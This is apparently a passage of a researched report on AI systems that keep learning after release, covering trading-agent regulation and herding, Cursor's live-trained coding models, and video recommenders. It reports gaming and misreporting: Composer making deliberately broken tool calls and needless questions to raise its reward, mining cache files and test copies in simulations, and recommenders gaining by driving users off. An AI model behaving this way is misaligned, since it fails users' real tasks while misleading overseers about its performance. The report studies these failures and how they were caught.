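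A firm could measure this by giving the old and new versions the same market situations and counting the decisions that differ. The old version should be the last one a person approved. Comparing against the previous week's version would miss slow drift, as Nasdaq's 10% alert does. If each weekly update changes a random 2% of decisions, and the firm requires a new approval once more than 10% differ from the approved version, the agent would need one in the sixth week.

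Even this measure can miss a dangerous update. An agent that changed only 1% of its decisions would pass easily, but that 1% might include all its decisions in a market crash. The set of situations therefore needs to include many extreme ones, but past data contain few.

RTS 6 also requires firms to record who made each material change, who approved it and what it consisted of. That is simple for ordinary code. For a network like Nasdaq's, a literal record of what changed would be a list of more than 35,000 numbers, from which an inspector could learn very little. A record of how the agent's decisions changed would be more useful.

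### Continued learning under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, explicitly covers continued learning, but only in systems it classes as high-risk. Developers of these systems must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the data the system later learns from, which the Act calls a feedback loop. For example, a lending agent that wrongly rejects applicants from one town gets no data on whether they would have repaid, so new data cannot correct its mistake. The trading agents that stopped placing large orders after a run of bad luck had a similar problem.

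A high-risk system also has to pass an assessment before release, and another after any substantial modification. If a system keeps learning, changes that the developer determined in advance and documented for the first assessment do not count as substantial. The developer has to describe the planned changes, including changes in performance, and how the system will continue to meet the Act's requirements. The SEC took a similar approach when it approved fixed limits for Nasdaq's timer and let the network change within them.

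Trading algorithms are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In finance, the list covers judging individuals' creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices for their life and health insurance. The Act therefore regulates feedback loops in a lending agent but not in a trading agent, even though a trading agent's orders change the prices it learns from. The list focuses on threats to people's health, safety and rights, and leaves market stability to financial regulation. RTS 6, the relevant financial rule, does not mention such feedback loops.

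The high-risk duties have not started yet. Most were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as lending, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

### How similar agents can deepen a fall

RTS 6 and the market access rule mainly make each firm responsible for its own systems. They offer less protection against herding, in which many traders buy or sell at the same time. Agents that are similar enough can herd the first time they trade in the same market, without the adjustment to one another over time that collusion requires.

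Suppose ten agents each sell heavily on one day in twenty. If their decisions are independent, all ten will sell on the same day about once in 10 trillion days. If they are copies of one model and receive the same data, all ten will sell together on one day in twenty. Agents from different firms would fall in between, depending on how much their models, training data and rewards have in common.

When the agents do sell together, the fall in price can trigger more sales. In an invented example, bad news lowers a share's price by 2%. Five agents have learned to cut their holdings when the price drops, and for every 1% fall, each sells enough to push the price down by another 0.15%. Their combined sales turn the first 2% into a further fall of 1.5%, which causes another of 1.125%, and so on. The total is

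total fall = first fall ÷ (1 − n × k)

where n is the number of agents and k is the further fall that each one causes for every 1% drop. Here that is 2% ÷ (1 − 0.75), or 8%. Agents that buy when prices drop work in the opposite direction:

| Agents in the market | Further fall per 1% drop | Total fall |
|---|---|---|
| One that sells | 0.15% | 2.4% |
| Five that sell, two that buy | 0.45% | 3.6% |
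| Five that sell | 0.75% | 8% |
| Seven that sell | 1.05% | No limit until they run out of shares or others buy |

A firm that tested its agent alone would see a fall of 2.4% and might reasonably consider the agent safe.

Speed makes the problem worse because few people can react when each round of selling takes seconds. If each round took an hour, other investors would have time to notice that the share was cheap. If they bought half of what the agents sold, the total fall would be 3.2% instead of 8%.

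Learning after release could also increase k. An agent that sells early in a crash loses less than one that sells late, so retraining on data from the crash may teach every agent to sell sooner and in larger amounts. If k rose from 0.15 to 0.18, the same bad news would cause a fall of 20%. Continued learning does not always make agents more alike, since agents that trade different shares learn from different experiences, but a crash affects all of them at once and they learn much the same thing from it.

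### Evidence from funds and simulations

Funds have acted alike without AI. In August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds, which trade by mathematical rules, suffered large losses within days while the overall stock market was fairly calm. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo found that a simple strategy like those the funds used lost almost 7% in three days, then gained nearly 6% on the fourth. They suspected that one or more funds had suddenly sold a large portfolio, causing losses at other funds with similar holdings, which then sold too.

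The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, gives a more recent example. In many government bond markets, hedge funds that follow similar strategies trade with a lot of borrowed money. When they reduced their positions in French bonds, they apparently contributed to the rise in France's borrowing costs. The effects on other countries were limited and the market for UK government bonds worked well, so similar strategies do not always lead to a wider crisis.

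Evidence on whether AI agents herd is mixed. In 2025 Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, had language models take part in a trading experiment designed to reveal herding. The models relied more on their own information than human traders did and copied the crowd less. This result is reassuring about herding caused by copying, but less informative about agents that act alike because they are similar, which is what central banks mostly worry about. The models also herded when their instructions led them to maximise profit and following others was the profitable choice.

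The Bank of England is using simulations to study this second cause. It wants to find out when trading agents behave alike and whether this could make a crisis worse. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, described the work to Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). In the experiments, called Project Logos, agents based on language models manage portfolios in an artificial market. The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own.

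Breeden gave no results in her letter or in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026). In late November, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) described the project as still under way. The most useful experiment would vary how similar the agents are while keeping everything else the same. Its results might still not apply to agents like Aiden, which learn from rewards in a simulator and have not been trained on accounts of market crashes.

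Breeden also wants to explore whether agents could pursue public goals alongside profit. In the example, a penalty for selling into a falling market might reduce k from 0.15 to 0.10 and the total price drop from 8% to 4%. But if only one of the five firms adopted the penalty, the price would still drop by 6.7%, and that firm would hold more of the shares than its rivals. Firms therefore have little reason to adopt it unless regulators require it of everyone.

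### How the Bank of England's position has changed

In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, considered how firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability. He warned that trading agents could create an "increasingly brittle and highly correlated financial market" (quoted in Pound Sterling Live's *Unstoppable in a Crisis*). He proposed testing each agent in simulated markets with many others, which would address the weakness of testing each one alone.

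In October 2025, however, Hall told the Treasury Committee that the Bank did not currently see a systemic risk from AI in financial markets. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, he named herding as a possible future risk and said the Bank's job was to monitor developments and look for dangers it had not thought of. The committee later accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden rejected this criticism in April 2026. In her assessment, which was similar to Hall's, firms had not adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the system, but the risks were likely to grow, perhaps rapidly.

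In June she went further, telling a European Central Bank conference that existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was probably unrealistic to have a person approve everything agents do. She said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but this could change quickly. If agents reacted alike to the same events, they could make a crisis worse, especially if their goals had drifted from the original ones. Reuters reporter Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a potential shift after years of officials insisting that existing rules were sufficient.

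Hall returned to the subject on November 11 in a speech titled "Principals and Agents" (Bank of England, *Speeches*). Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Hall warned of collusion, greater volatility and threats to liquidity. Two weeks later, the Bank said in its stability report that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, both individually and in groups. It also warned that financial firms were becoming more closely connected because they relied on the same technologies and suppliers.

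Hall's 2025 remarks described how firms used AI at the time, so these warnings do not contradict them. Business Quarter reports that the committee still considers agents to have limited use in the most important financial functions. In an October 2026 survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 80% of firms that answered the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled. On a separate question about how freely agents could act, 46% of firms had agents that took actions within set restrictions, 22% had some with conditional autonomy, and only 2% had any with broad autonomy.

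The survey counts firms of many kinds and does not measure how much money their agents control. The 2% could be unimportant or could include a firm large enough to move a market. The Bank's change of tone is therefore based mainly on how fast AI is improving and spreading, and less on any harm trading agents have already caused.

### Robinhood's agents and the question of responsibility

Agents are also reaching small investors. On May 27, 2026, the US broker Robinhood began letting customers connect an AI agent to a dedicated account and have it trade shares. Less than a month later, seven Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about such services. They asked for answers by July 31, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Several competitors, including Public, SoFi and Coinbase, had introduced similar products since March.

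Robinhood treats the agents as other companies' tools, which it does not control, supervise or audit, and customers accept all the risk of the agents' trades. The lawmakers fear this lets brokers avoid their usual duties to investors, and they asked when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. The market access rule partly addresses these concerns by requiring a broker that connects customers to an exchange to check their orders for obvious errors and enforce limits, whoever or whatever chose the trades. But those checks would not stop an agent from making a long series of bad trades of normal size.

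Customers receive a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. This gives each customer a kill switch, but it only works if someone is paying attention, and Knight's staff ignored the warnings they received.

The lawmakers also asked about herding. Suppose 500,000 customers each let the same model manage $2,000. Every account is small enough to pass any limit on a single customer, but the model's decisions could move up to $1 billion. To detect this risk, a broker or regulator would have to know which accounts use the same model. EU firms must already identify the algorithm responsible for a decision in their trade reports, but this does not reveal whether two firms' algorithms rely on the same company's model.

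### Stopping a whole market

Breeden suggested that regulators might need the equivalent of circuit breakers or kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Existing circuit breakers pause trading after a large price move. At most times of day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends it for the day. The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) describes the danger as a feedback loop among agents that respond identically. A pause interrupts such a loop and gives people time to decide whether the lower price makes sense.

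A trading pause can work very quickly. During the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's automatic safeguard stopped trading in the main share index future for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price soon began to recover.

The same afternoon also supports the main objection to kill switches. As prices became erratic, many trading firms' safeguards paused their programs. Each pause made sense for the firm, but together they removed most of the buyers and sellers from the market. Some shares of well-known companies briefly traded at one cent, and others at $100,000.

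Loss limits at individual firms can do similar damage in the herding example. When the price falls, the two agents that buy lose money, so they may well reach their limits before the five that sell. If their firms then switch them off, the total fall grows from 3.6% to 8%. Stopping an agent is also risky when it manages a hedge, a position that offsets the risk of another position, because the firm still holds the other position but loses the protection.

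Halting trading for everyone avoids this imbalance, but investors who expect a halt may rush to sell before it begins, which makes the halt more likely. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and an early close after a 7% fall. It closed the market early on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of the opening, and regulators then suspended it. Hui Chen and colleagues showed in a mathematical model published in 2024 that a circuit breaker can increase volatility and raise the chance of reaching the price that triggers it. Trading agents might be especially prone to selling before a halt, because an agent trained to avoid being stuck with falling shares could learn exactly where the threshold is.

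A switch that stopped only AI agents would need a legal definition of such an agent and a reliable way to recognise its orders. It might remove buying agents along with selling ones. Slowing agents down seems a better first response than stopping them. For example, a regulator could limit how much of its holdings an agent may sell in a minute once prices have fallen sharply. This would give other investors time to buy without closing the market. Nasdaq's timer works in a similar way, switching to a longer wait when prices become unstable. Agents might still learn to sell before the limit applied, so regulators should test the rule in simulations with many learning agents before relying on it.

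## Cursor's coding models, retrained on users' reactions every few hours

The company Cursor makes a code editor of the same name and trains two of its AI models on how programmers respond to them. The first, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit after every keystroke or cursor movement. If the prediction seems likely enough to be right, the editor shows it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The second, Composer, carries out whole tasks on request, such as finding out why a page loads slowly, by searching the code, editing files and running commands.

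Cursor was releasing a new Tab model about every two hours when it described Tab's training in September 2025, and a new Composer model as often as every five hours when it described Composer's in March 2026. It gets millions of results a day, while it may take years of results to tell whether a trading agent is skilled or lucky. A bad suggestion also usually distracts a programmer for only a moment. Few live systems are better suited to learning from use, but Composer still learned two ways to hack its reward.

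### When it pays to suggest nothing

Wrong suggestions are distracting, so Tab has to learn when to show none. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the idea with a simplified reward. Tab earns 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it, and 0 if it shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

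0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

The average reward is above zero only when p is more than 25%. Tab should therefore show a suggestion with a 40% chance, which earns 0.15 on average, but not one with a 10% chance, which earns −0.15. The designers can set any other threshold t by making the two rewards 1 − t and −t. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on whether Tab can jump to another place in the code and suggest more.

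GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter to decide whether to show a suggestion. In 2022 Parth Thakkar found that the filter computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor wanted the model that writes the suggestions to make this decision itself, because it already processes far more information about the code than those 11 features contain.

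### The policy gradient and fresh data

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient, the same family of methods that the currency-trading agent used. That agent could calculate what any other position would have earned. Nobody can calculate how a programmer would have reacted to a suggestion that never appeared, so Tab has to vary its behaviour and learn from the reactions. The training program moves the network's weights in the direction

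average of [R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives action a in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. A positive reward therefore makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose that a single weight w sets the probability q of showing a suggestion, with q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−w)). The gradient term is then 1 − q when Tab shows the suggestion and −q when it doesn't. At first w is 0, so q is 50%, and users accept this kind of suggestion 10% of the time. The average is

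0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.15) + 0.5 × (−0.5) × 0 = −0.0375

If the program changes w by that amount, q falls from 50% to 49.1%. If users accepted the suggestion 40% of the time, q would rise to 50.9%.

Like Aiden's training method, the formula needs on-policy data. Suppose later updates have lowered q to 10%. The correct average is now 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.15), or −0.0135. But Tab showed the suggestion half the time in records from the first version, so averaging over those records would give 0.5 × 0.9 × (−0.15), or −0.0675, and the update would be five times too large. The program could correct this by multiplying each old record by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, here 0.2. But such corrections become erratic when the two versions differ a lot, and they can't help with a suggestion that the old version never made.

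Cursor therefore has to keep releasing new versions to get usable data. Jackson and colleagues reported that releasing a version and collecting data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million per cycle. Even if only a tenth of them led to a suggestion, the sampling error in the measured acceptance rate would be about 0.03 percentage points.

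The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor did not publish the rate itself, but whatever it was, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The main benefit was that Tab made fewer unwanted suggestions, which its reward encouraged. For example, if users had accepted 300 of the old model's 1,000 suggestions, they would accept 38.4% of the new model's 790, or 303, and rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487.

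### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is a much larger model than Tab and learns mostly in simulation. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor has the model attempt each practice task several times in a copy of the real product, then updates the weights based on how good the solutions are. Cursor also trains it on live use because, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a programmer is harder to imitate than a programmer's computer. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell that it is in a simulation, and then tries tricks that raise its reward there.

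In each live cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions with the current version. It converts users' reactions into rewards, updates all the weights and tests the new version, then releases it if the tests show no significant decline. The cycle takes about five hours, so most of the data are still on-policy when Cursor uses them. This is gated retraining, like Nasdaq's, but with up to 33 releases a week instead of one. For Tab, Jackson and colleagues describe no test between updates.

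Live training is also noisier than simulated training. In a simulation, the program can compare several attempts at the same task, but a real user sees and reacts to only one answer. That reaction depends partly on how hard the task was and how patient the user is, so Cursor needs very large batches of data.

One of the release tests, CursorBench, consists of tasks from the company's own engineers. These are more realistic than the tasks in most public tests. The typical task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and the typical description is only 390 characters long. But no such test can detect very small declines. If it has 400 tasks and the model passes half, chance alone typically moves the score by 2.5 points, so a version that is 0.1 points worse will usually pass. As with Nasdaq's timer, such declines can add up unnoticed. At nearly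 five releases a day, a decline of 0.1 points in each would total about 14 points in a month.

To measure the benefit, Cursor ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. With Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues report these changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
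| Waiting time | −10.3% |

If these changes are relative and 80% of edits stayed in the code before, about 82% did afterward. The gain is modest, but Cursor compared groups over the same period, which gives better evidence than comparing two different months, as Nasdaq's statistics allow. Cursor did not publish the number of users or the margins of error. The first two measures are probably close to what the reward measures, so they are the most likely to improve even if the code got worse in other ways.

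### Broken tool calls

Composer acts through tool calls, which are short commands such as reading a file or running a program. It sometimes writes an invalid call, which the editor cannot carry out. Cursor at first discarded all examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Cursor has not published the rewards involved, but invented ones show why this raised the model's expected reward. Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. An honest attempt with a 20% chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6, which is worse than the 0 from a discarded example.

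| Chance of success | Honest attempt | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

The program threw away the examples with broken calls, but Composer still learned to make such calls from the examples that remained. On hard tasks, most genuine attempts failed, and each failure made genuine attempts less probable. Because the probabilities of all actions add up to 1, other actions became more probable, including the broken call, which was never penalized. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer broke its calls "deliberately", but this arithmetic produces the same behaviour without any intention.

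Cursor repaired the flaw by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples, but does not explain how it noticed the problem. The size of the penalty matters, because if it were only 0.5 in the example, the model would still do better on average by making a broken call on tasks where its chance of success was below 25%.

A penalty also becomes less effective as tasks get longer. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) explains that one failed tool call among hundreds barely affects the reward for the whole task. For that version, Cursor added a more precise method. At the point of the mistake, the training program inserts a hint, such as a list of available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to give similar probabilities without the hint.

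### Questions that avoided risky edits

Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user for clarification. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and asking a question instead produced no code that could be penalized. With the same numbers as before, an edit with a 40% chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.2, while a question has a reward of 0.

This was harder to fix than the first hack because a question is often the right response. Nobody wants a broken tool call, but a programmer who has made an ambiguous request may well prefer a question to a wrong guess. Jackson and colleagues say that, without a fix, Composer would have asked more and more questions until the share of responses with edits eventually collapsed, because a quirk in the reward meant that "the incentive never reverses".

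They don't describe the quirk, but many training methods could cause such a collapse because they reinforce an action only if it earns more than average. Suppose Composer gets five kinds of request equally often, and its edits earn 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, for an average of 0.4. If the program leaves questions out of the comparison, a question always counts as neutral, which is better than an edit that earns less than average. Composer therefore replaces the two kinds of edit that earn less than 0.4 with questions. The average of the remaining edits is now 0.6, so the edit that earns 0.4 is replaced too. The average then rises to 0.7, and the edit that earns 0.6 is replaced. Composer ends up editing for only one request in five, although none of the edits it gave up was doing harm on average.

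Cursor caught the decline by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then changed the reward to keep the rate stable. In the example, it could do so by including questions in the average with a reward of 0, so that a question would score lower than any edit with a positive reward. It could also give each question a penalty of 0.1, in which case asking would score higher than editing only if the edit had less than a 45% chance of being right.

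Tab also receives a reward of zero whenever it shows no suggestion, however often that happens. Cursor chose this because a programmer who gets no suggestion just keeps typing. But a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets only questions still has the bug. Letting an agent do nothing without penalty is therefore safe only if users lose little when it does nothing.

By mid-2026, Cursor was also directly testing agents' judgment about when to ask for clarification or object, and when to trust a user who has already confirmed a decision. AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), based on a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson, describes these tests. No single rate of questions suits everyone, because users want different balances between questioning and trust.

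### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, because each step between a user's reaction and the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where it simply earns a higher score, because real users have work to finish and will notice when it isn't done. Each attempted hack then reveals a flaw in the training system.

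The two hacks only partly support this. Both times, real users got a failed command or an unneeded question instead of code. Training still favoured the behaviour because their annoyance never affected the reward. In the first case the program discarded the example, and in the second the part of the reward that mattered measured only edits. Engineers noticed the falling rate of edits and intervened. Jackson and colleagues' argument depends on a reward that "truly captures what users want", but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to do that.

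Cursor has also caught some cheating in simulations, as it did in live use, by examining how the model earned its reward. For some of Composer 2.5's practice tasks, Cursor deleted a feature from a working program and had the model rebuild it. Once, the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what the deleted function had looked like. Another time, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct the interface of third-party software. Cursor discovered both cases with automated monitoring tools. According to AI Engineer, agents also looked for answers in old versions of the code and online copies of public tests. Cursor responded by removing the old versions during tests and limiting which websites the agents could visit.

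Real users do make some tricks useless. In a simulation, a model might pass a test by writing code that only returns the expected answers. A programmer who tried any other input would notice this and delete the code. The claim is therefore reasonable for failures that users see quickly and that affect whether they keep an edit.

### Failures that users do not notice

Users usually react within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit, but many software faults take far longer to appear. The code may contain a security hole, fail only on a rare input, or work well but be so tangled that changing it a year later takes days. If the user keeps such an edit, it receives the same reward as a good one.

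Training may even favour the faulty code. Suppose Composer can write a login page with or without a check against a certain attack. The version without the check is shorter and easier to read, so users keep it 81% of the time, compared with 80% for the safe version. If an edit gets a reward of 1 when it stays and −1 when it doesn't, the unsafe version gets 0.62 on average and the safe one 0.60. No single user would notice the difference, but the large amount of data that lets Cursor measure small improvements also lets its models learn small bad preferences. Models that flatter their users can gain approval in the same way.

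The faults may harm people who don't use Cursor. If an attacker exploits the login page, the victims are the customers of the programmer's company, whose reactions never enter the training data. The best protection is tests that don't depend on users' reactions. Cursor has separate tests for code quality and for editing when the user had only asked a question, but such tests cover only the faults that somebody thought of.

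Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents work alone for hours, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should help with faults that show up when the program runs, but it may make hidden faults a bigger problem, since someone who gets 2,000 changed lines at once will probably read them less carefully than someone who gets 20.

Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. These would be easier to manipulate deliberately, because each user would supply a larger share of the training data. A hostile user who contributes 100 sessions supplies 0.01% of the data if the model learns from a million sessions, but 1% if it learns from one company's 10,000.

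### The cost of keeping users' sessions

To learn from live use, a company has to collect records of it, and others can steal those records. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, from November 13, 2026, explains that an attacker obtained an access key Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a supplier that helped train and run its models. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, mostly from 2025. The records came from users who had not turned on Privacy Mode, and Cursor had permission to train on them.

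The theft affected fewer than 0.05% of those users, but a few records contained passwords or keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools and later to place a malicious extension in its online marketplace. The extension was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 people may have downloaded it.

The stolen records had been stored for later analysis and were not part of the live traffic. The five-hour cycle has little use for old sessions because they stop being on-policy within hours. A company that used live data only for this cycle could delete it almost immediately, so a theft would expose much less data.

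### Later models and other companies

Cursor may no longer run the five-hour cycle. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and Cursor now develops its leading models with SpaceXAI, also known as xAI. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6*, from the same month, describes training on model-written examples and then reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, but does not mention live training. Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.7*, which describes the reinforcement learning behind the next model, does not mention it either. SpaceXAI does say that Grok 4.6 received extra training on anonymized data from work done in Cursor. Robinson also described a slower process, in which people decide what the next model should learn with the help of users' ratings, comments and A/B tests.

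Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, also bases its reward and training runs on feedback from real users. It describes this as a way to improve successive training runs, and has not reported updating its models every few hours.

The one outside attempt to reproduce Tab's method had no real users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes training a small open model to fill gaps in code, with another AI model scoring each answer from 0 to 10. The average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly higher than the score of a model about 20 times as large. The experiment shows that the algorithm can learn from one answer per request. But an AI judge scores each answer immediately and never has to maintain the code, so the experiment didn't test how well programmers' reactions work as a reward.

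## Recommendation systems and ChatGPT, which learn from people they influence

A video site's recommendation system learns from what people watch, but its recommendations can also change what they want to watch. Cursor's coding models learn from users' reactions too, but a programmer has a task to finish and will often notice when the code doesn't work. Someone scrolling through videos or asking a chatbot for advice has no similar way to check the results. An agent that learns from these people can raise its reward by serving them better or by changing them so that they are easier to please.

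### YouTube's recommender

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that Google used to suggest videos on YouTube's home page and beside the video a user was watching. With each action, the agent chooses a video from a catalogue of millions. It observes the user's history on the site, which a recurrent network condenses into a list of numbers. The reward is zero if the user doesn't click on a recommended video, and otherwise depends on what the user does. The agent counts the rewards from the next 4 to 10 hours. It was one of many programs that nominated videos, and a separate ranking model chose among the nominations.

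Google trained the agent with a policy gradient method, which, like the one used for Cursor's Tab, needs on-policy data. YouTube collected data every few hours and updated the agent many times between releases, so its data were always somewhat out of date. The agent also learned from recommendations made by other programs, including some the engineers did not control.

An agent picks up the old policy's biases if it treats such records as its own. Chen and colleagues showed this in a simulation with ten videos worth 1 to 10 points. The old policy chose the worst video most often (10 times in 55) and the best one least often (once in 55), and averaged 4 points. An agent that learned from these records without a correction learned to choose each video in proportion to its value times the old policy's probability of choosing it. It would average 5.5 points and pick the best video less than 5%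 of the time. With a correction, the agent learned to choose the best video every time.

### The importance weight

The correction multiplies each record by an importance weight:

w = π(a | s) ÷ β(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the new policy chooses action a in situation s, and β(a | s) is the probability that the old policy chose it. Records of actions that the new policy favours therefore get more weight.

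Suppose the old policy showed a cooking video 80% of the time and a documentary 20% of the time. People watched the cooking video for 4 minutes on average and the documentary for 10, so the old policy earned 5.2 minutes per recommendation. The new policy would show each video half the time. The weights are 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 0.625, for the cooking video and 0.5 ÷ 0.2, or 2.5, for the documentary. The estimate for the new policy is

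0.8 × 0.625 × 4 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 10 = 7 minutes

which is correct, although nobody has used the new policy yet.

The method becomes unreliable when the old policy rarely took an action. If it showed the documentary once in 1,000 times, the weight is 500. A set of 1,000 records then has a 37% chance of containing no documentary, in which case the estimate omits the 5 minutes the documentary should contribute. If the set contains one showing, and the viewer fell asleep and left it playing for an hour, that record alone adds 30 minutes to the estimate.

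YouTube capped the weight at about 20, so the sleeping viewer in the example would add only 1.2 minutes. But the cap also makes the estimate too low, because the documentary would contribute 0.2 minutes on average instead of 5. When Chen and colleagues raised the cap to about 148 in a live test, users spent 0.52% less time watching videos. They suggest that without a tight cap, the agent can learn too much from a few actions that happened to earn high rewards.

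The problem is worse for a series of recommendations, because an exact correction also multiplies in the weights of all the later actions. Ten weights of 2 multiply to 1,024. YouTube kept only the current action's weight and accepted a small bias. In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) kept several weights when they trained a music recommender, and estimated that this performed better than keeping one. But the estimate came from recorded data and relied on importance weights and a model of listeners' reactions, so it needs a test with real listeners.

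YouTube also had to estimate β, because it had no record of the old probabilities. Small errors matter most for rare actions. If the true probability is 0.1% and the estimate is 0.05%, the weight is twice what it should be.

### What changed for YouTube's users

The importance weight has another drawback on a page that shows many videos, because training pushes the agent to put nearly all its probability on the single best one. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each update by

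K × (1 − π)^(K − 1)

where K is the number of videos the agent picks. With K at 16, the multiplier is about 14 for a video with a probability of 1%, but only about 0.6 for one with a probability of 20%. Training stops promoting a video once it is likely to appear somewhere on the page, which leaves room for others.

They tested each change on live traffic:

| Change | Time spent watching | Videos watched |
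|---|---|---|
| Training on some randomly varied recommendations | +0.07% | not reported |
| Importance weight | no significant change | +0.53% |
| Adjustment for picking several videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out that the gains can't be added together, because each improved version became the baseline for the next test.

With the importance weight, the share of nominations going to less popular videos nearly tripled. Chen and colleagues take the 0.53% rise in videos watched as a sign that people enjoyed themselves more. However, total watching time hardly changed, so people spent slightly less time on each video, which could equally mean they gave up on more of them.

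### Recommenders in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the recurrent agent of 2018 was probably no longer YouTube's main source of recommendations. *PLUM* (2025) tests a new YouTube recommender built on a language model against an older one that contributed to most of the recommendations users saw. The older system used a transformer, the type of network behind language models, rather than a recurrent network. The type of network does not show whether YouTube still trains that system by reinforcement learning.

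The Chinese video company Kuaishou uses reinforcement learning in its recommendation system. Its *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single model that replaces the usual chain of nominating and ranking programs. The model handled about a quarter of requests in two of the company's apps, and time spent in those apps rose by 0.54% and 1.24%. These figures cover the whole new system, so they don't show how much reinforcement learning contributed.

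OneRec learns largely from a reward model, a second network that predicts how much a user will like a recommendation. *OneRec* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, explains that this is necessary because each user reacts to only a tiny fraction of the videos. The reward model can score any video immediately, but an agent trained this way learns to maximize the scores even when they are wrong. Matveev and colleagues similarly criticize such systems for learning to match the reward model instead of maximizing long-term reward. Kuaishou's next version, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), also trains directly on real users' reactions. It did better when the data included reactions to OneRec's own recommendations, as expected of a method that works best with on-policy data.

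Many recommenders still only predict the next click. *RecoMind* (2025) describes the move to reinforcement learning as "costly, risky, and resource-intensive" for a company with an existing system. A recommender trained only to predict clicks also has less incentive to influence its users, because its training doesn't reward changing them for later benefits.

### When changing the audience pays

Suppose a news site has two equally large groups of readers. Its recommender predicts the first group's clicks correctly 90% of the time and the second group's 60% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 75%. If its recommendations annoy half of the second group into leaving, its overall accuracy rises to 80%, although it predicts nobody's clicks any better than before.

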